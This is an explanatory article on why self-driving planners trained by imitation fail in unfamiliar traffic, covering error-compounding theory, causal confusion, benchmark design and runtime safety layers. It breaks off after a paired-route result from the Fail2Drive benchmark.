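# Why driving networks trained by imitation fail in unfamiliar situations, and how a runtime safety layer protects against it

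## What imitation driving and a safety layer are

In imitation driving, engineers build a self-driving car's planner by training a neural network to reproduce an expert's recorded driving. They train it offline, before it controls any vehicle. The network usually plans well in traffic that resembles the recordings but can plan very badly in unfamiliar traffic. A safety layer is a separate program that runs in the vehicle and repairs, rejects or replaces the network's plan before the vehicle follows it.

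In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven recent driving models on pairs of simulated routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something that was absent from the training drives. In one pair, the first route is an ordinary street of the kind that TransFuser++, a network that plans from camera images and LiDAR (laser distance measurements), handles well. On the second, trucks, vans or hay bales block the full width of the road, and a driver should stop and wait until the simulator clears it after 60 seconds. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. The training drives had included obstacles that a car could get around but none that blocked the whole road, so the network had no example of stopping and waiting at such a blockage.

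### What a planner receives and returns

The planner computes where the vehicle will go next, and planning networks differ in how much their input has already been processed. End-to-end networks take sensor data. Among the models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, TCP uses one front camera plus the vehicle's state and route, UniAD uses six cameras, and TransFuser++ adds LiDAR. Other planners receive a scene produced by separate perception software: a map of the lanes, the positions and speeds of other road users, the state of the traffic lights, and a route. In *PILOT* (Pulver, Eiras and colleagues, 2020), the network receives this kind of scene as a stack of grey top-down images, one for each of several future moments, showing the road layout and the predicted positions of other road users. It also receives numbers such as the current speed of the ego vehicle (the one the system is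 driving), and a reference path sets the route to follow. Using a clean scene lets researchers study planning separately from perception, but a good result then doesn't show how the planner would behave if the perception software missed a pedestrian.

The network's input can be very limited. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a small network, PDM-Open, that receives only the centre line of its route for the next 120 metres and the car's motion over the past two seconds, with no information about other cars.

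The planner returns a trajectory, or plan, which is a timed sequence of positions, and often speeds, for the next few seconds. PDM-Open returns sixteen points half a second apart, which cover eight seconds. A controller then converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration. The planner runs again long before the vehicle reaches the end of a plan. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) ran their motion planner ten times a second, which leaves a total of about 100 milliseconds per plan for the network and any safety layer behind it. Each new plan starts from wherever the previous ones have left the vehicle, so an error in one plan becomes part of the input to the next.

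### Behaviour cloning

Imitation learning is any method that trains a network to reproduce what an expert did. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on fixed recordings, with no further interaction. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) traces the approach to ALVINN, a 1980s network, and NVIDIA's later PilotNet, both of which mapped camera images directly to steering. Today's networks are deeper and take richer sensor data, but *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that the central supervised formulation has not changed.

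It begins with recording an expert's drives. Engineers then cut the drives into moments and pair each one with what the expert did next: the situation at that instant is the input, and the trajectory that the expert drove over the following seconds is the answer. Training adjusts the network until its own trajectories lie as close as possible to those answers. Pulver and colleagues measure closeness by squared distance:

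$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \rho_i^{\theta}-\rho_i^{*}\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded situations, $N$ the number of points in a trajectory, $\rho_i^{*}$ the expert's positions in situation $i$ and $\rho_i^{\theta}$ the network's. The network's adjustable parameters are $\theta$, and the last term, weighted by $\mu$, discourages large values of them. PDM-Open is trained on the same principle, with about 177,000 samples, but uses absolute instead of squared distance.

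This formula has no term for collisions. Two plans that each miss the expert's path by half a metre get the same loss, even if one drifts into open road and the other scrapes a parked car. The network learns to avoid parked cars only because the expert avoided them.

The expert is often a person. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan dataset, for which operators drove manually, safely and in a natural style. The dataset avoids the mixture of manual and automated driving found in most others, because a network might pick up less desirable habits from the automated part. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, staying under 60 km/h and trying to avoid collisions. The driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network that copied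 those drives perfectly would run red lights.

The expert can also be a program. Pulver and colleagues used an optimiser, which searches for the trajectory that minimises a mixture of discomfort and poor progress while respecting constraints such as staying on the road and not colliding. Its criteria are explicit, and engineers can run it on any situation, including one the network has reached by mistake, whereas a recording of a human driver covers only the situations that driver met. They trained a network to copy the optimiser because the optimiser is slow. In one of the paper's example scenarios it needed 175 milliseconds per plan on average, too long to produce ten plans a second, while the trained network followed by a quick correction needed 44. Hand-written rules can also serve as the expert, as in the simulated training of *LEAD* (2025), which leaves open whether its lessons carry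 over to human demonstrations.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the vehicle meets when driving. A situation unlike the training data is out-of-distribution, or OOD.

Some of the shift comes from the network itself. Its plan is slightly off, the vehicle ends up slightly out of place, and the next input is a situation that the expert was never in, where the next plan may be worse. This is policy-induced shift, which much of the literature calls covariate shift. In the notation of *Flow-ERD* (2026), a work on simulated traffic, behaviour cloning minimises

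$$-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid H_t),$$

that is, it makes the recorded next state $s_{t+1}$ as probable as possible given the recorded history $H_t$. When the model runs by itself it receives another history, $\hat H_t$, which its own earlier outputs have built. Training never fitted the model to $\hat H_t$.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three networks on junction turns that they normally complete, but rotated the car by 4° at the junction entry. A network can easily produce a heading error of this size by itself. When the car was rotated in the direction to which each network was sensitive, the networks failed 18–32% of the turns (3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44). Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect. The paper also compared one network's plans from two sets of starting points inside junctions. When the network started from positions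 that the human driver had passed through, its planned position two seconds ahead was more than a set distance from the human path on 2–3% of frames. This rose to 12% when it started from positions it had reached by itself.

External shift comes from the world, such as a new city, an unknown obstacle or strange behaviour by other road users. The blocked road is one example. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested the effect of a new city by training a network called UrbanDriver only on drives from Las Vegas, then running it in simulation in other cities. On a scale where 1 is best, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The amount of shift evidently varies between cities. The drives came from the nuPlan dataset, which leaves out heavy rain and night driving because they would have degraded its perception data. Both are therefore external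 shift for any network trained only on nuPlan.

### What a safety layer can do about it

A safety layer acts on the network's output without changing the network itself. It can repair the planned trajectory. In PILOT, an optimiser starts from the network's trajectory and searches for one that meets limits on collisions, road edges and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A safety layer can also check the plan and replace it if it fails. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a verifier rejects any trajectory that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and the vehicle makes an emergency stop if no candidate passes. Finally, a safety layer can hand over control when the situation seems unfamiliar. A detector estimates how much the present situation differs from the training data and, beyond some threshold, passes control to a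 more cautious planner or to a person.

These depend on different information. At the blocked road, TransFuser++ had detected a vehicle, so a collision check using the same detections could plausibly have caught the bad plan. In a harder variant, Gerstenecker and colleagues closed the road with a wall, usually one bearing a full-size picture of a road. TransFuser++ did not detect the wall, so a check that relied on its detections would have passed the plan.

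### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the network's plan with the recorded drive. The plan does not affect the recording, so every input comes from the expert's drive and policy-induced shift cannot arise. In a closed-loop test, usually run in simulation, the plan moves the vehicle, so errors affect the situations the network faces next.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Dauner and colleagues compared PDM-Open with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. PDM-Open scored 86 in open loop, against 38 for the Intelligent Driver Model. In closed loop, with traffic that reacted, PDM-Open scored 54 and the Intelligent Driver Model 77. In one scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model took a different lane from the human driver.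 Open-loop scoring penalises this, although it is good driving. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but then extrapolated its own small errors and veered off the road.

More recent networks still show this gap. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, scores four-second plans that each start from a single view on or near a recorded drive. Gao and colleagues found that four leading networks planned 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same networks drove by themselves in closed loop, they completed 9–68% of turns, depending on the network and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. A high open-loop score is therefore weak evidence of safe driving.

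Closed-loop testing has its own difficulty because the other road users must be simulated. In non-reactive simulation, they repeat their recorded movements, even if the ego vehicle is now in the way. In reactive simulation, the other vehicles respond to it. nuPlan has them follow the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that this may favour planners that use the same model. In tests by Dauner and colleagues, an unchanged replay of the recorded human drive scored 94 in non-reactive simulation but only 80 in reactive simulation, since a replay cannot respond when other traffic departs from the recording.

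### CARLA, nuPlan and interPlan

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that comes with free urban layouts, buildings and vehicles (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). Users choose the sensors and the weather. Because everything in it is synthetic, researchers can stage situations that would be dangerous on a road, but success in CARLA does not establish success outside it. The simulator records events such as collisions and drifting onto the pavement, and benchmarks built on it turn these records into scores. Gerstenecker and colleagues report a Driving Score, a Success Rate over the routes, and the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

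nuPlan starts from real traffic. It consists of 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and a simulator that sets up 15-second scenarios from the recordings. Its planners normally receive the interpreted scene, with hardly any perception error. The closed-loop score multiplies a few pass-or-fail criteria with a weighted average of others:

| Criterion | Role in the score | Possible values or weight |
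|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Stays in the drivable area | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
| Makes progress | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
| Drives in the permitted direction | multiplier | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Keeps enough time to collision | average | weight 5 |
| Progress along the route | average | weight 5 |
| Keeps to the speed limit | average | weight 4 |
| Comfort | average | weight 2 |

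The weights add up to 16, so a drive with no points for comfort and full marks for everything else gets 14/16, or 87.5 on the 0-to-100 scale that most later work uses. If the car is at fault in a collision with another vehicle, the drive normally gets 0, however smooth it was. The benchmark score is the mean over all scenarios, most often the 1,118 scenarios in a selection called Val14.

A high mean score can hide complete failures. The system of Le Large and colleagues averages 94.18 in reactive simulation, the best result in their comparison, but scores zero in 17 of the 1,118 scenarios. A mean of 100 is not quite attainable, either. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining at-fault collisions to the benchmark itself. Five of those scenarios begin in or immediately before an unavoidable collision, and the recordings for the other five contain unstable or phantom objects.

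nuPlan's larger weakness is that most of its scenarios are easy. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes on purpose, scores 92 on Val14. Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, a set of 80 scenarios that alter nuPlan scenes by adding obstacles and road users or by moving the goal. It has ten scenarios of each of eight types: construction zones, accident sites, jaywalking pedestrians, parked vehicles to edge past, parked vehicles to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. PDM-Closed scores only 42 on interPlan, and the system of Le Large and colleagues scores 54.10. Because each type has only ten scenarios, a single success or failure can change a type's score by ten points, so small differences within a type mean little.

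interPlan keeps nuPlan's score and changes three things. The share of the required lane changes that the vehicle completes joins the weighted average. The penalty for driving against the permitted direction lapses where the only way past leads through the oncoming lane. And a vehicle that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the whole scenario, even if it stopped safely. A safety layer whose only fallback was to brake and stay put could thus avoid a collision in the overtaking scenarios and still score nothing in them.

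## Why a network trained on recordings fails in unfamiliar situations

Because of policy-induced shift, a network's error rate can be much higher when it drives than on the recordings. Since 2010, theorists have studied how much this shift can harm a network that copies the expert almost perfectly on the recordings. Their answers range from very little harm to exponentially growing errors, depending on what they assume about the actions, the vehicle and the data. Some common failures happen without small errors accumulating.

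### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of an imitated drive can grow with the square of its length. In their setting, a drive has $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The cost can stand for anything undesirable, such as being outside the lane. At each step the network either chooses the expert's action or makes a mistake, and $\epsilon$ is its average rate of mistakes over the situations that the expert visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

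$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^{*})+T^{2}\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi^{*}$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the network. Each is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every situation.

The derivation is short. Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the vehicle is still in a situation that the expert visits. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the network's error rate at step $t$ in such situations. These rates average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After it, the vehicle may be somewhere the expert never was, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. The extra cost is therefore at most

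$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^{2}\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the network can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can spoil. A network that plans ten times a second and errs once in 10,000 steps takes 600 steps in a one-minute drive. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected extra cost would be 0.06 steps, but the bound allows up to 36. For a two-minute drive, the expected extra cost would double to 0.12 steps, while the bound would quadruple to 144.

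Some problems reach this worst-case bound. Suppose a network errs only at the first step, with probability $T\epsilon$, and can never recover. Its average error rate is still $\epsilon$, but its expected extra cost is $T^2\epsilon$. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, the same argument gives about half as much. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, each from the item before. If the program errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 items when it has to work from its own previous output.

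The derivation assumes that the network drives in the same world as the expert, with the same roads, traffic and vehicle. It also counts any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, however small the difference. The bound allows for a network that never recovers from a mistake, though an expert usually could. A driver who finds the car half a metre off centre steers back within a second or two. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could limit the cost of any single mistake to $u$, the extra cost would be at most $uT\epsilon$, which is linear in $T$ when $u$ is constant. But in that result $\epsilon$ is the network's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself, and behaviour cloning neither measures nor reduces that rate. Dataset aggregation is a training method designed to reduce it by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

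### How a small sideways error grows

Counting mistakes leaves out how far the vehicle is from where it should be. Suppose that every plan adds 1 centimetre of sideways error, always in the same direction, and that the planner runs ten times a second. If $y_k$ is the offset from the lane centre after $k$ steps, in centimetres, then

$$y_{k+1}=a\,y_k+1,\qquad y_0=0.$$

The factor $a$ describes what happens to an offset that is already there.

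| Effect of each step on the existing offset | After 1 s | After 5 s | After 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by 10% ($a=0.9$) | 0.07 m | just under 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| It persists ($a=1$) | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| It grows by 5% ($a=1.05$) | 0.13 m | 2.09 m | 26 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It crosses the line after about 3.4 seconds with $a=1.05$ and after 8.5 seconds with $a=1$. With $a=0.9$ it never crosses, although the network makes the same new error at every step. The figure of 26 metres only illustrates how fast the formula grows, since the car would have hit something long before drifting that far.

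The middle row matches the quadratic bound. If offsets persist, they add up over all steps to 12.75 metres after 5 seconds and 50.5 metres after 10, so doubling the drive roughly quadruples the total. In the bottom row, the total grows faster than quadratically, but the quadratic bound can still hold because it caps the penalty for each step at 1, however far off course the car is.

The factor $a$ depends on both the vehicle and the network. A car doesn't return to the lane centre by itself, so $a$ falls below 1 only if the network steers back. If the expert always drove near the centre, the recordings contain few examples of steering back. Heading errors are more dangerous than the sideways offset alone suggests, because a car pointing 4° off course at 10 metres per second moves sideways by 0.7 metres every second until something corrects it. This may be why the networks that Gao and colleagues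 tested were so much more sensitive to a small rotation than to a small sideways shift.

### When the length of the drive need not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the second factor of $T$. They analysed networks that assign a probability to each possible action and are trained with the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's action. Added up over a drive, these losses equal the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training therefore makes whole expert drives probable, which lets the theory bound $p$, the probability that the network departs from the expert at least once during a drive. Even if everything goes wrong after a departure, the expected extra cost is at most $Tp$.

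With $n$ recorded drives by a deterministic expert, who always does the same thing in the same situation, $p$ is at most of the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies among which training can choose. The resulting bound on the extra cost is of the order of

$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

according to the summary by Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, who give $T^2/n$ for earlier analyses. The remaining $T$ only reflects that a longer drive has more steps on which to incur cost. Expressed as a share of the worst possible cost, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the drive.

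This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes $\epsilon$ as given. In practice, $\epsilon$ depends on the amount of data, and longer recorded drives contain more data. A driving network uses the same parameters at every step, so it gets $nT$ examples from $n$ drives. If its error rate falls in proportion to $1/(nT)$, then $T^2\epsilon$ grows only in proportion to $T/n$. With separate parameters for every step, each set would get only $n$ examples, and the quadratic growth would return.

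The other conditions are less likely to hold for driving. Human drivers are not deterministic, and for a stochastic expert the bound weakens to the order of $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. Ignoring constants, if the deterministic bound is 1% of the worst possible cost, the stochastic bound is 10%, and halving it takes four times as many drives.

The theorem also requires that some policy in $\Pi$ reproduce the expert exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't do this, for instance because their sensors differ from the expert's senses, and considers the problem common in practice. A driver may brake because a pedestrian has made eye contact or because an ambulance is audible. A planner that receives only the positions and speeds of other road users gets neither cue, so it will sometimes be wrong however many drives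 it trains on. The paper argues that such a learner has to interact with its environment, which offline training rules out.

The condition hardest to meet in driving is that the network often chooses exactly the expert's action. This condition makes sense for a short list of actions such as "keep lane" and "change left", but steering angles and positions are continuous. If the expert steers 2.00° and the network steers 2.01°, that counts as a mistake, so a network that drives very well can have an error rate of 100%. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From $n$ exact samples of a function that is never steeper than 1, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, yet its expected rate of exact mismatches is still 1, so the guarantees of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues are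 true but useless in this case.

### Why continuous actions are harder

Distance seems the natural way to measure errors in continuous actions, and one might hope that a well-behaved vehicle would keep small distances small. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it need not. They consider systems that are stable in a strong sense. If two copies of the system start in different states $x_1$ and $x_1'$ and receive different actions $u_k$ and $u_k'$, then

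$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x_{t+1}'\rVert\le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x_1'\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\lVert u_k-u_k'\rVert,\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

The effect of any disturbance thus shrinks by a constant factor at every step, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it.

Even so, they construct a family of such problems in which training can reach a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the expert's situations, up to a constant, while the error in closed loop is at least of the order of

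$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^{2}}\right\}.$$

$L$ limits how steeply the network's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 11 after 50 steps and 131 after 100. The result applies when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the network is smooth, responds only to the current state, and is either deterministic or adds noise that doesn't depend on the state. It holds for any training method that uses only the recordings, including reinforcement learning with the true cost function, but not if the learner can try actions in the environment.

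The proof rests on two systems that look identical in the recordings and need opposite corrections outside them. Each has a state with two coordinates, $y$ and $z$. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the equations for $y$ are:

| | Next value of $y$ | Expert's action $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.5y+0.75z+u$ | $-1.5y-0.75z$ |
| System 2 | $-0.875y+0.75z+u$ | $0.875y-0.75z$ |

In the relevant recordings $y$ is always 0, so both experts choose $u=-0.75z$ and both systems respond in the same way. The learner therefore cannot tell from the recordings which system it faces. A smooth network that copies this behaviour must act approximately as $u=-0.75z+ay$ near $y=0$, and the data do not determine $a$. If an error makes $y$ nonzero, each step multiplies $y$ by $1.5+a$ in System 1 and by $-0.875+a$ in System 2. These two numbers are 2.375 apart whatever $a$ is, so at least one of them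 is larger than 1 in absolute value, and in that system the error grows exponentially.

To produce the first error, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of starting states, where the expert's action is a complicated function that a network can learn only approximately. The approximation error pushes $y$ away from 0 at the next step. The expert never makes this error, so its demonstrations don't show how to correct it. Both systems are stable when left alone, so a network that did nothing would be safe, but it would fail to copy the expert's $-0.75z$. In System 1, the influence of $z$ normally brings $y$ back, and copying the expert cancels that influence.

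When networks were trained on a system of this kind, their error on held-out recordings fell during training while their closed-loop cost rose, so selecting the network with the lowest held-out error would have been a mistake. Over time, purely random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the system's own stability damped the noise.

### Exceptions to exponential growth

The proof holds only for networks that meet all of its restrictions, and two popular designs don't. With action chunking, the network chooses several actions at once, and the system executes them all before running the network again. During the chunk, an error can't feed back into the network's output, and a stable system damps it. In the experiments, chunks of four and eight actions performed better than single actions and avoided exponential growth in the error.

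Diffusion policies generate an action by refining random noise, so their randomness can vary with the state. A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose an offset $x$ becomes either $\rho x+u$ or $-\rho x+u$, with $\rho>1$, and the learner doesn't know which sign applies. A policy that chooses $u=\rho x$ or $u=-\rho x$ with equal probability has a 50% chance of cancelling the offset at each step. Once cancelled, the offset stays at 0, so the chance that any remains after $t$ steps is $2^{-t}$, but an offset that remains will be very large. A policy with access to past steps does even better, because it can infer the sign from the first response and then apply the right correction.

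Varied data can also remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread widely and smoothly enough, ordinary behaviour cloning has a closed-loop error that grows only in proportion to $T$ times the training error, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. The proof assumes that the expert stabilises the system and that the expert's policy and the learned policy are both smooth. In the two-systems example, a few recordings with $y\neq0$ would have shown which correction to make. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops training methods based on chunking and added variation in the data.

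Another remedy is to divide the continuous actions into bins and train with the log-loss, as many robot models do. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the error from rounding actions to bins can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie prove that it grows only polynomially with the horizon if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that it gives nearly the same probabilities to the same actions in similar states. It isn't enough for the chosen action to change gradually with the state. They also find that simple bins of equal width meet this requirement more easily than learned sets of actions, which can have a small rounding error on the expert's data and still cause large losses.

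If the system is unstable without the expert, changing the network's design is no longer enough in the worst case. For such systems with enough state dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error grows like $2^T$ up to a constant limit, however the network is designed or trained. Widely spread recordings are an exception, because the guarantee for them only requires the system to be stable with the expert in control.

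### How far these assumptions fit driving

The exponential result shows that some imitation problems are hard, but it doesn't show that driving is one of them. Its most important assumption is that the learner doesn't know how the system responds. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that if the dynamics were known, the learner could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Engineers know quite well how a car responds to steering and braking, and in most planners a separate controller follows the planned trajectory. The assumption therefore fits other road users better than it fits the car itself. If the expert always left a comfortable gap, the recordings contain little information about what a driver behind will do when the ego vehicle cuts in too closely.

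Unlike newer planners based on diffusion, networks trained on squared distance, such as the one in PILOT, give one trajectory for each input and so come close to the smooth, deterministic policies in the theorem. A planner that returns several seconds of driving gets little benefit from action chunking if it replans ten times a second, because the vehicle executes only the first tenth of a second of each plan and the network's errors affect its input almost at once. Executing longer pieces of each plan would weaken this feedback, but the vehicle would react later to a pedestrian who steps into the road.

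The range of situations in the recordings probably matters most. Human drivers wander a little within their lane, so the recordings include small sideways corrections, but drivers seldom enter a junction pointing 4° in the wrong direction. A network may therefore have $a<1$ for small offsets and $a>1$ for heading errors, and its average error on the recordings would not show the difference.

### Copying a correlate of the expert's action

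Memory solved the problem of the unknown sign above, but in behaviour cloning it can also make driving worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road, no driver is there to brake and turn on the light, so the first network doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

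This is causal confusion, in which the network bases its action on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. In the recordings, this correlate predicts the action at least as well as the true cause does. When the network drives, its own actions produce the correlate, which is then no longer connected to pedestrians and traffic lights. Held-out recordings don't expose the problem, because the expert drove those as well. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same symptom, a low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance.

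In driving, the most common correlate of the driver's next action is the vehicle's own recent motion. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded as 300 steps, repeats the same action at 299 of them and changes it only when the light turns green. A network that always repeats its previous action matches the driver at 99.7% of these steps but never sets off. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion. PDM-Open's high open-loop score shows how much a planner can predict from its route and past motion alone.

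de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input of networks that learned simple control tasks and Atari games. In the game Pong, the extra information improved prediction on held-out demonstrations and lowered the score in play. They also reprint driving results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V, where one network received the car's past positions and another did not:

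| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out drives (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts vary a lot (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), and the original experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause, so the table is only suggestive. de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving projects in which adding history also hurt performance. *GABRIL* (2025), which introduces a method that uses records of where people look, still describes such causal confusion as common.

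More recordings of the same kind don't reliably help, since the correlation holds in them too. To tell a cause from a correlate, engineers generally have to intervene, for example by switching the brake light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. Without an intervention, they have to decide which inputs to hide or weaken during training. Removing all history can create another problem, because the planner may then be unable to estimate how fast another car is approaching.

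### Averaging over valid manoeuvres

Some failures come directly from the loss, even when the situation is familiar and the recordings are unlimited. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road. Half of the drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half 1.5 metres to the right. If the network plans to pass at position $y$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(y-1.5)^2+\tfrac12(y+1.5)^2=y^2+2.25.$$

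The minimum is at $y=0$, which leads straight into the obstacle. The loss is 2.25 for the collision and 4.5 for either of the manoeuvres that people drove. In general, squared error is lowest at the mean of the expert's answers, which can be a bad plan even when each answer is good. This can also happen with timing. If half of the drivers turn before an oncoming car and half wait for it, the average plan enters the junction between those two times, when no driver did.

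PDM-Open uses absolute distance instead of squared error. If drivers split evenly between passing on the left and on the right, every position from 1.5 metres left to 1.5 metres right of the obstacle's centre has the same expected loss, so training doesn't favour passing over colliding. If 60% of drivers pass on the left, the left-hand path has the lowest expected loss, whereas squared error would still favour a position only 0.3 metres from the centre.

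A program used as the expert gives one answer per situation, so exact ties of this kind disappear. But the program may pass on the left when an obstacle is 10 centimetres right of centre and on the right when the obstacle is 10 centimetres left of centre. A network whose output changes smoothly has to move gradually from one answer to the other, so for some positions in between it plans a path into the obstacle.

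Networks that output a probability for each of several manoeuvres don't need to average them, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as the usual reason for choosing diffusion policies. The planner then has to commit to one manoeuvre, because if it drew a new one at random ten times a second, it could switch between left and right until there was no room for either.

### Situations that the recordings do not contain

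The results on accumulating errors compare the network with an expert in the same world. A new city or a strange obstacle breaks that comparison before the network has made any mistake. Ross and colleagues write the aim of ordinary supervised imitation as

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^{*}}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big],$$

where $d_{\pi^{*}}$ is the distribution of situations $s$ that the expert visits and $\ell$ is the loss. A situation with no probability under $d_{\pi^{*}}$ contributes nothing to this average. Two networks can agree on every recorded situation, and so have exactly the same loss, while one brakes at a blocked road and the other accelerates. Which of them training produces depends on the network's design and on how it happens to extend what it learned elsewhere.

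One can still bound the damage if the new situations overlap with the old. When the loss lies between 0 and 1,

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}\le\epsilon+\mathrm{TV}(d_{\text{new}},d_{\pi^{*}}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Consider a network with an error rate of 0.1% on its training cities. If 5% of the situations in a new city have no counterpart there and the rest occur in the usual proportions, its error rate can rise to about 5%. The errors would also be concentrated in the unfamiliar situations, where it might be wrong every time.

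More recordings from the old cities would lower $\epsilon$ but leave the other term unchanged. Imitating the expert more closely reduces policy-induced shift, and perfect imitation would eliminate it, but external shift would remain. Even a network that copied the recorded behaviour perfectly could do anything in front of an obstacle that no recording contains.

External shift can also expose causal confusion. In a city where people nearly always cross at marked crossings, a network could learn to slow down for the painted stripes instead of the pedestrians. It would perform well there, both on the recordings and in closed loop, but it would not slow down for a pedestrian who crossed where there were no stripes.

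## Measuring how driving degrades outside the training data

A planner's score in unfamiliar traffic depends on its general skill and the difficulty of the task, as well as on the shift from its training data. A network that completes 55% of unfamiliar routes might complete only 60% of ordinary ones. To isolate the effect of the shift, researchers change one condition, hold the rest fixed and compare the results.

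### Pairs of routes

Older CARLA benchmarks can't provide this comparison because they mostly test networks on the kinds of scenario and the objects that appeared in training. Fail2Drive, the source of the blocked-road example, adds 17 new classes of scenario and forbids training on them. Its 200 routes are arranged in 100 pairs and average 219 metres, short enough that Gerstenecker and colleagues can usually trace a failure to a single cause. They ran every model with three random seeds and averaged the results.

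If $s_i$ is a model's score on the familiar route of pair $i$ and $s_i'$ its score on the shifted route, the relative fall is

$$D=\frac{\sum_i s_i-\sum_i s_i'}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, completed 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the shifted ones, a fall of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms. The falls reported below are relative unless given in percentage points.

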